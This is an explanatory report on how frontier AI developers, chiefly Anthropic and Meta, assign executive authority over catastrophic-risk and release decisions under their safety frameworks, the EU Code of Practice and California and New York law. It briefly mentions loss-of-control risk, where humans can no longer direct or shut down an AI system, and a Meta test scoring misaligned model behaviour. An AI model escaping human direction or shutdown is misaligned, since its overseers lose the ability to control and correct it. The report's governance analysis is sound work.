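# Which frontier AI developers designate a named executive for catastrophic-risk decisions

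## What a safety framework decides, and what counts as naming someone

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best-known ones outside China are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a document that explains how it tests its most capable models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Meta's the Frontier AI Framework. Under any of these frameworks, somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, but the frameworks differ a good deal in how clearly they identify who that is.

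METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one in September of that year. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set thresholds of dangerous capability, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, and nine give conditions for calling off a release. METR also found provisions on accountability in all twelve, but that category includes stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight, so a company can have such provisions without saying who approves a model.

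### From test result to release

Frameworks tend to follow the same sequence. The developer evaluates a model, compares the results with a threshold, applies safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and then approves or refuses deployment, which usually means release to customers or the public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, is detailed enough to trace one case through these steps.

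To test hacking ability, for example, the developer gives the model a series of offensive cyber challenges. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test makes a dangerous model look harmless. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. The template sets one at the point where a model can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer needs security good enough to keep most malicious attackers from stealing its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Before releasing it, the developer must also check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

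Applying the framework takes judgment as well as measurement. Suppose the model solves 45% of the challenges, and the testers suspect that better tools would raise its score above the threshold. Somebody has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and that decision is a risk determination. Another determination concerns residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Identity checks stop some attackers, but others will borrow or buy an account, and no test score can settle whether the remaining danger is tolerable. The template also adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are, and somebody has to choose its size.

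In the template's summary, the final step goes ahead "only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable", but the clause doesn't specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable. A later chapter of the template covers responsibilities, but a real framework can leave the decision-maker unspecified, and someone could read the whole sequence of steps without noticing the omission.

### Five questions and five possible answers

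To find out who holds power over a release at a given company, one has to ask:

1. Who assigns the risk level, by ruling that a model has or has not reached a threshold?
2. Who recommends what to do about it?
3. Who makes the final decision on the risk or the release? Whoever does so is the decision owner.
4. Who oversees the decision? Oversight means review by a body that did not make it, usually a committee of the board of directors.
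5. Who can change the framework itself?

The person who assigns the risk level can matter as much as the decision owner. If an evaluation team concludes that a model is below every threshold, the extra safeguards never apply and the decision owner may have little left to decide. The power to amend the framework has a similar effect, since a company could raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Some decision owners may also delegate the decision, so the person who approves a model may not hold the title listed in the framework.

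On who decides, a framework can give five kinds of answer:

| Answer | Invented example | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Named individual | "Priya Nair decides whether we release a model." | The person |
| Named office | "The Chief Safety Officer decides whether we release a model." | The person, if the company makes public who holds the post |
| Class of executives | "A vice president or someone more senior must approve each release." | The rank |
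| Council | "The Release Council approves each model by majority vote." | The body, and its members if the company lists them |
| Nobody identified | "We release a model only after concluding that its risks are acceptable." | Only that the company decided |

Naming a person is the most precise option, but the name goes out of date when that person leaves. An office lasts longer, and a title like chief executive identifies someone just as well as a name, because anyone can look up who holds it. An internal title is less useful if the company never announces who holds it. If the framework specifies only a class of executives, an outsider knows how senior the approver must be but not which of perhaps dozens of people it was, and a product team that one executive turns down might try another. A council lets more people examine the evidence but makes it harder to hold any one member to account,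 particularly if the company publishes neither the membership nor the voting rule.

### What "responsible for" can mean

A framework can also leave the answer unclear by making somebody "responsible" for a risk. Another invented sentence, "The Head of Model Safety is responsible for catastrophic risk," could mean three things, and it doesn't commit the company to any one of them. The executive might do the work, running the tests and writing a report for someone else to act on. The executive might make the decision, with the power to hold back a model that the chief executive wants to ship. Or the executive might answer for the outcome, and have to explain to the board or a regulator what went wrong, possibly after other people made the decision.

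The same caution applies to a "risk owner", an employee responsible for managing one specific risk. A risk owner for cyberattacks might work full-time on that risk and still have no power to stop a release. Wording such as "approves" or "makes the final determination" is better evidence of a decision owner than any title.

### What governments have asked for

In July 2023 several companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers testing by insiders and outside experts, protection of model weights, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. It contains almost nothing on internal responsibility beyond a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". No company had to name a decision-maker, in public or to the government.

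At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all seven developers listed above and Zhipu.ai of China. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixth commitment covers accountability and includes "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to keep the earlier promises. The seventh calls for public transparency about the first six, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information and for disclosures that would increase risk.

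Together, those two commitments imply that outsiders should learn something about who does what, but they do not require companies to name anyone publicly. A company that described its committees and their duties could fairly claim to have complied. The UK government's press release for the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), likewise refers to "accountable governance structures" rather than accountable people.

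The European Union went into much more detail. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act* (2025), describe the code as voluntary and date its final version to 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way.

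Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on large-scale risks, commit to "defining clear responsibilities" across all levels of the organisation. The chapter then sorts those responsibilities into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees the company's handling of risk.
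- Executives who run the risky business itself, such as a Head of Research or Head of Product, own the risks and manage them.
- At least one other executive, for example a Chief Risk Officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as a Head of Internal Audit gives the board assurance that the processes are adequate.

The job titles are only examples, and the chapter does not require signatories to name anyone who holds them. "Ownership" in the chapter means managing risks. A separate commitment covers the decision to go ahead with a model or hold it back, and it applies to "Signatories" in general. A company could therefore fill all four roles without stating which of those people approves a release. The regulator may receive some of the missing detail, because a signatory normally has to give the EU's AI Office a report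 before putting a model on the market, including a description of how it decided to proceed. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California followed on 29 September 2025, when its governor signed Senate Bill 53 into law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators made frameworks mandatory because they found that, although the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

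On responsibility, the framework must describe the developer's "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". This wording implies that someone makes that decision, but the law does not require the developer to publish the person's name or title.

Large developers must still follow the frameworks they write, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't. If a developer's framework gives the decision to its chief executive and a product manager makes it instead, the developer risks a penalty. A developer whose framework identifies nobody runs no such risk. This is a reason to keep the wording loose, though probably a weak one for companies of this size. Developers can amend their frameworks, but must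 publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. Moving the final decision from one office to another would plausibly count as material.

New York briefly had stronger wording. Its original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review's summary. Even that wording would not have specified whether the same people approved releases. Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the requirement with a duty to publish a California-style framework that describes internal governance. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

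### Why some developers publish two frameworks

The companies that made the White House commitments intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Legal frameworks have not simply replaced voluntary ones, however. A developer can revise its existing framework to satisfy the law, or leave it unchanged and write a separate compliance framework.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) took the second course. It published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's law and the EU Code, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. (Microsoft's voluntary framework has also carried the title Frontier Governance Framework, so the title alone does not show which kind of document it is.)

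OpenAI has two documents partly because they cover different risks. METR lists three categories of danger in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The EU Code requires attention to harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI's compliance framework covers both. A separate document lets a company address the risks on a regulator's list without rebuilding the system its own staff use.

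Legal exposure is a likely further reason, although OpenAI does not give it. California's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one a developer publishes under the law, so promises that appear only in a voluntary document may fall outside it. Those promises still carry some legal risk, because the same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But if only the voluntary framework identifies the decision owner, a company could let someone else approve a model and arguably still comply with the framework that the state enforces.

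## Anthropic: a Responsible Scaling Officer who decides with the chief executive

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The chief executive is Dario Amodei. The officer is harder to identify because the policy does not name them and the title is unique to Anthropic.

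The policy's changelog lists nine versions since September 2023. The office has existed from the start, but for the first year its holder had no stated power over releases.

### From monitoring compliance to approving models

Anthropic introduced the office in version 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, as the seventh of eight procedural commitments. The officer was a member of staff "responsible for ensuring that our Responsible Scaling Commitments are executed properly", and the commitment did not mention any power to approve decisions. The officer had to report any deficiencies every quarter, and substantial failures sooner, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

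It is unclear who approved models in 2023. If a model in training set off a warning sign and the matching safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. Version 1.0 of the policy did not assign that judgement to anyone. If the test had been too cautious, the company had to write new evaluations and update the policy before resuming training. The board had to approve every update after consulting the Trust, so it could hold up a training run. If a model had already passed the next danger level, the policy called for an urgent meeting of "stakeholders including the CISO and CEO" (the CISO is the head of information security) to decide whether to delete the model's weights. It did not name the Responsible Scaling Officer among those stakeholders.

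Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, made the officer a decision owner. It described the holder as "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy, and listed seven duties:

- proposing updates to the policy to the board
- approving relevant training and deployment decisions, based on assessments of capabilities and safeguards
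- checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy
- overseeing implementation, including whether it gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible noncompliance
- promptly telling the board about noncompliance that poses a material risk
- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

The same version reduced the board's role. Anthropic explained in the changelog that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. From then on, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and the two executives judged the argument.

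Anthropic also published a review of its first year under the policy on its running page of updates. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility in the policy and better tracking of compliance, which had been the officer's main job that year.

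Anthropic did not change the office in its two policy revisions of 2025. In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, it again promised to maintain the position, and in version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, it repeated the seven duties and the approval procedure. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the commitment to have an officer from the first policy through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

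Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and has amended it four times since. The changelog lists no change to the officer's powers in those amendments. Version 3.4 gives the officer six duties. Telling the board about serious noncompliance is no longer one of them, because it is now an obligation of the company as a whole. The officer still approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but is now "responsible for the implementation of this policy" rather than for reducing catastrophic risk.

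That change could matter in a dispute, because an officer charged with reducing catastrophic risk can object to a model that satisfies every rule but still seems too dangerous. An officer charged with implementing a policy has weaker grounds for doing so. In practice the difference may be small, since the officer has to approve the Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks.

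| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's responsibility | Proper execution of the commitments | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implementing the policy |
| Officer's power over releases | None stated | Approves, with the chief executive | Approves, with the chief executive |
| What the board and Trust receive | Evaluation results and quarterly reports from the officer | The decision and the evidence, before Anthropic goes ahead | The decision and the evidence, promptly after approval |
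| When the board and Trust must approve | Changes to the policy (Trust consulted) | Changes to the policy (Trust consulted) | Changes to the policy (Trust consulted), and Risk Reports that lean on comparisons with competitors |

### How a determination is made

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is this subjective, the decision depends a good deal on who makes it.

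The procedure in force at the time dated from version 2.0. It began with a quick check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had tested in full. Further testing was required only after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements to existing models. The officer could order a full assessment even if neither applied.

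After a full assessment, Anthropic compiled a Capability Report, which contained the test results, the argument that the model was still far enough from the threshold, and a recommendation on deployment. The policy did not specify which staff wrote it. The report went to the chief executive and the officer, who decided whether the argument succeeded and settled any questions about deployment. Internal teams and outside experts gave feedback, generally to improve Anthropic's methods for next time, though on high-stakes issues the two executives would "likely" ask for it before deciding. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Trust "before moving forward". The board and the Trust did not have to approve the decision, but they would learn of it in time to object.

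If staff could not show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it. That normally meant moving from the company's standard safeguards (ASL-2) to a stricter set (ASL-3). Anthropic then had to argue in a Safeguards Report that the stricter measures were good enough. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to reapprove the measures at least once a year. If the full measures were not ready, the two could approve temporary ones that gave the same level of assurance, and had to share the plan with the board and the Trust. These rules were in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

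Since the rewrite, a single Risk Report has replaced both documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the first under version 3, assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's systems as a whole, and a new edition is due every three to six months. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft and the feedback for "final review and approval". After approving the report, they promptly share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Trust.

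This is stricter than before in one respect, because the two executives now receive internal criticism before they decide. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version left out something important. But the board and the Trust are no longer guaranteed advance notice, and notice given "promptly" after approval could come after a model's release.

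Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but when it releases one significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. Version 3.4 sets out no approval steps for this analysis. The officer's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions presumably covers the release, but the policy does not define "relevant", and it gives the chief executive no explicit role in releases between reports. The rules are somewhat clearer for certain powerful models that Anthropic uses only internally. If it starts using one between reports, the next Risk Report must explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

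### The part played by the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes the Trust's members as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Until 2026, its role in particular risk decisions was to receive reports.

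The Trust now has one direct power over the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its models add little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument "plays a major role", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The safeguard is well placed, because a company in a race could use the argument to justify almost any release. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. Unless the board or the Trust objects, that judgement will probably fall to the same two executives the rule is meant to limit.

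Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report, requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers, and requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. A review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each find that a public version omits too much. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The comments therefore arrive after the two executives have approved the report, though Anthropic hopes to finish reviews earlier in future.

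The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the Trust is much of a safety check. He argues that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Much of the Trust's influence depends on how its members interpret technical evidence that Anthropic prepares. Still, to overrule the Trust, the founders would have to win over the employees, which is much harder than persuading one colleague to sign a report.

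### Who has held the office

Two people have publicly held the post, both co-founders with another senior job. Sam McCandlish was the officer for the first year, while he was also chief technology officer. In October 2024, Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy and announced that Jared Kaplan would succeed him. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, and the company began looking for a Head of Responsible Scaling. Kaplan also had another full-time role. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum ten months before he took over, gives his title as Chief Science Officer.

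The officers' names come from announcements. Since 2023, the policy's clause on the officer has referred only to "a designated member of staff", so a reader of the policy alone cannot tell whether Kaplan still holds the post. Anthropic can replace the officer without amending the policy, and therefore without a board vote or a changelog entry. Version 3.4 does not require it to announce the change.

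A chief science officer understands the evidence and has the standing to argue with a chief executive, but also helps lead the research that produces the models and may want them released. The EU's Code of Practice separates research from risk monitoring, so someone in Kaplan's position would be an awkward fit for its monitoring role, although Anthropic could give that role to someone else. Version 3.4 has no rule about what other jobs the officer may hold.

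### Whether the officer can stop a release

The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two approvers. The most natural reading is that both must agree, because the Risk Report goes to both for approval and the officer's duty to approve deployment decisions would mean little if the chief executive could go ahead regardless. On this reading, either can block a release that depends on the report.

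The officer had another argument under versions 2.0 to 2.2, which required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. The company could hardly claim to have done so if the officer was unconvinced. The rewrite removed that default. Version 3.4 makes the officer responsible for interpreting the policy, and a determined officer could presumably use that role to insist that both signatures are necessary. But the policy does not use the word "veto" or provide a way to break a deadlock. It also does not require anyone to tell the board about a deadlock, because the duty to share a decision begins only when both executives have approved a report.

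Version 2.0 gave the officer the clearest individual powers. The officer could order a full assessment and could limit further training of a model just below a threshold until stricter safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 drops both powers because it no longer uses the assessment system they belonged to. The officer can still find that a public Risk Report omits too much, which can force an external review but does not stop a release.

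The value of a veto would also depend on the officer's job security. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts, or who can end it. If the chief executive can reassign the officer, as chief executives usually can with staff, an officer who refuses to approve a model may soon be replaced. Being co-founders has probably given the officers so far some protection. Under the registration statement, Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the Amodeis, would share control of a company holding 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A co-founder is hard to remove, but is also close to the chief executive whose decisions he is supposed to check. A future officer hired from outside would be less close to the chief executive but would have much less job security.

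If a chief executive bypassed the officer, other parts of the policy would apply. Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. The board, most of which is elected by the Trust, could then act against the chief executive. This could take months, and customers would be using the model in the meantime.

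The officer has a firmer position on changes to the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If proposals must be joint, a chief executive who wanted to raise a threshold to make a release easier would need the officer's support as well as the board's.

### The compliance framework

These arrangements are all part of a voluntary policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, as California's SB 53 was about to take effect. In version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, the company says it addresses the statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks". The policy does not establish that the officer has the same authority under the compliance framework, and SB 53 does not require it. Unless that framework also gives the decision to the officer, the officer's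 authority rests mainly on Anthropic's promise.

The policy and the California law also address different dangers. The policy defines catastrophic risk as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, while the law's definition includes far less severe harm. A cyberattack could easily do enough damage to meet the law's definition, but version 3.4 of the policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. An officer who only implemented the policy might therefore have little to do with a risk that the law counts as catastrophic.

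### Criticism of the 2026 rewrite

The sharpest published criticism concerns the rules that the two executives apply. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions, and that the new policy is built around flexibility. A more flexible policy leaves more to the people who apply it. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the prescribed safeguards were in place. Since version 3.0, they have had to decide whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. That question is much more open, and a chief executive has obvious commercial interests in the answer.

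Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. After readers commented on version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require a pause. This does not answer Mowshowitz's objection, because Anthropic was always free to stop and he was complaining about the loss of commitments to do so.

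## Meta: from an unnamed leadership team to the Chief AI Officer

Meta also gives these judgements to two people, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, but the Director works for the Chief AI Officer. Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, they decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied. One passage lets either of them approve the model's deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Meta does not appear to have publicly named the Director.

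### The leadership team of 2025

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, Meta described its safety work in a submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Meta, 2023). Meta explained at length how employees and outsiders had tested Llama 2, its main language model at the time, but did not say who had approved the release.

The company's first safety framework followed on 3 February 2025, in time for the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In this Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) listed catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and described "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. It sorted models into three levels:

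- A critical model was one without which a threat scenario would not happen. Meta would stop developing it if safeguards could not reduce the danger.
- A high-risk model gave "significant uplift", a large boost to someone attempting a threat scenario. Meta would not release it, and would try to bring the risk down to moderate.
- A moderate model gave no such boost, and Meta could release it.

Meta admitted that nobody could yet measure uplift with definitive numbers. Experts would assess it, and "senior-level decision-makers" would approve the final assessment. Research or product teams, with reviewers from other departments as needed, would then look at the risk that remained after safeguards. Finally, "a leadership team" would ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release.

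Neither phrase identifies anyone, and Meta did not name the leadership team's members or chair, or give a voting rule. The two groups may have been the same people. Meta also did not say who could change the framework, and gave the board no part in it.

Meta had no Chief AI Officer in February 2025, so it could not have given the job to one then. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, appointed Wang to the new post that summer. Fortune (2025) reported the appointment on 30 June, along with the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which united the company's AI teams under Wang.

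### What changed in April 2026

Meta renamed the framework and rewrote much of it for version 2. According to the change log, the company "named" the Chief AI Officer and the Director as "responsible decision-makers", though it gave only their titles. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), says that the company strengthened how it makes deployment decisions, but doesn't mention that it had specified who makes them.

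| | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the risk level | "Senior-level decision-makers" approve the assessment of uplift | The Chief AI Officer and the Director |
| Who reviews the remaining risk first | Research or product teams, and other reviewers as needed | The same |
| Who approves release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director in one passage, the Chief AI Officer in another |
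| Who oversees the process | Not stated | An internal governance function and the board, in general terms |
| Who approves changes to the framework | Not stated | The Director and the Chief AI Officer |

The officers probably rule on more models than the leadership team did. The glossary of Meta's 2025 framework defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, which would exclude a model that only kept pace with competitors, although the introduction included models that "match" the best. Version 2 covers any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models, and any model that takes at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the same scale that California's law uses.

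Meta also softened the instructions attached to each level. For a critical model, "stop" became "develop with mitigations", and for a high-risk model, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old framework also let Meta continue with a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. But the new framework explicitly allows Meta to release a dangerous model if someone judges that the safeguards work. Meta released Muse Spark this way. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards and as moderate or lower after them.

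### Setting the risk level

Staff usually test a model without its safeguards, to find the most harm it could do. The Chief AI Officer and the Director then assign the model to one of the three levels. The level determines the security and other measures Meta must have in place before considering deployment.

Some of the rules leave the two officers little discretion. In cybersecurity, testers start with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and holds back deployment until testers have tried the model on harder and more realistic attacks.

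Officers have more discretion over loss of control, where humans can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Meta uses the results of tests for this risk, along with other evidence, in a "holistic assessment" of the model. It gives some sample limits, including a score of at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour, but says it may revise them. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on what appears to be the same test, so a slightly lower limit could have put the model over it.

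Because the framework gives this step to the Chief AI Officer "and" the Director, they presumably have to agree on the level. The framework has no rule for disagreements. The provisional rating for hacking would delay a deployment at first, but it lapses when the harder tests are complete, and the two officers would then have no default.

### Who can approve a deployment

Section 2.1.3, on deployment decisions, uses "or" instead. After the review of residual risk, the Chief AI Officer or the Director decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. Under section 2.3, on accountability, deployment goes ahead after consultation with relevant teams and "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

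The Director can apparently order more tests or safeguards, but only the Chief AI Officer can approve a model's release. This reading relies on section 2.3. Section 2.1.3 refers readers there for more information, which suggests that section 2.3 is the fuller statement of the rule. Read literally, section 2.1.3 could instead mean that either officer can approve a model alone. It is the passage about the decision itself, and its "or" seems pointless if the Chief AI Officer always has to sign. The first reading seems better, but Meta does not explicitly settle the question.

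The two readings give different results in only one kind of disagreement:

| | If either officer can approve | If the Chief AI Officer must approve |
|---|---|---|
| The Chief AI Officer approves and the Director objects | Meta can deploy | Meta can deploy |
| The Director approves and the Chief AI Officer objects | Meta can deploy | Meta cannot deploy |

The Director therefore has no clear veto on either reading. The best argument for one is that the Director can "require" additional safeguards, which suggests that the Chief AI Officer cannot ignore them. But the Chief AI Officer has the same power to decide that no more are necessary, and Meta does not say whose view prevails. The Chief AI Officer's probably does, since the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer.

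For the same reason, a Director is unlikely to release a model that the Chief AI Officer wants to hold back, even if the wording allows it. The ambiguity probably matters more when the two agree, or when one of them is not paying attention. If either can approve, the Chief AI Officer could leave routine releases to the Director and later say, truthfully, that someone else made the decision, which wouldn't be possible if the Chief AI Officer's approval were required. Both readings could hold if the Director is a delegate who acts with the Chief AI Officer's standing permission, but the framework has no clause on delegation.

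The Director has a stronger position at the earlier step. By refusing to agree that a model is only moderate risk, the Director could keep the stricter requirements in force, much as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold approval of a Risk Report. This would work only if the Chief AI Officer accepts that the "and" means both of them must agree.

Meta's reports on particular models have not clarified this. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), on a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer, describes oversight by "key decision-makers such as" the two officers, alongside Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. The phrase "such as" allows for other decision-makers, and the governance section does not identify who gave the final approval.

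The wording could have legal consequences if version 2 is also the framework Meta must follow under California's SB 53. A release that the Director approved alone would comply with section 2.1.3 but arguably break section 2.3. The state's Attorney General would struggle to win a penalty on those facts.

### The Director's duties and reporting line

The Director "bears responsibility for executing" most of the work under the framework. This work covers risk assessments and safeguards throughout a model's life, the reports Meta publishes when it releases models, updates to the framework, and risk reports on models Meta uses internally. The Director is also responsible for "related deployments and disclosures". The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and "oversees the design, implementation, and operation" of the whole evaluation and mitigation process.

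"Executing" suggests doing the work rather than making the decision, so section 2.3 alone would make the Director look like a senior manager who prepares decisions for someone else. The earlier sections give the Director the power to set risk levels and require safeguards. Someone who does the testing and also helps judge it will know the evidence well but may be slow to notice its weaknesses.

Meta promises the Director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk assessment and mitigation. Including computing power is useful because thorough safety tests compete with training for the same chips. However, the Chief AI Officer is responsible for ensuring that the Director gets these resources, and also has the most reason to spend them on something else. Meta does not set a minimum budget or give the Director anyone to appeal to.

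The framework also does not provide for the Director to report directly to the board. When Meta published version 2, it was still developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished and with protection against retaliation. All such reports would eventually go to the internal governance function, the Director and the Chief AI Officer, including any report that the Chief AI Officer had approved a model improperly. Anthropic's policy at least lets staff raise concerns with an executive who does not report to the officer in charge.

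### Checks from outside the laboratory

Meta says it manages risk across the company through "lines of defense". In the usual version of this model, the teams that create a risk manage it day to day (the first line), a separate risk or compliance department checks on them, and internal auditors check both. Meta does not say which line the two officers belong to. The Chief AI Officer leads the organisation that creates the risk, so that office fits most naturally in the first line, and the Director's probably does too. Neither officer fits easily into the monitoring role in the EU's Code of Practice, because the Chief AI Officer runs research and the Director works for the Chief AI Officer.

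The internal governance function looks more like a second line of defense. It periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and oversees whether product teams comply with the rules, and Meta promises it sufficient access and resources. But a periodic review could easily miss the few weeks in which a model goes from final tests to release. Meta does not name the head of this function or say that the function can stop a launch.

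Meta also has a company-wide risk review for new launches, which must show that risks are sufficiently mitigated and verify the safeguards before launch. This could be the most useful check because it comes before release and is, at least on paper, mandatory. Its usefulness depends heavily on who conducts the review and whether they can overrule the Chief AI Officer, but the framework doesn't specify either.

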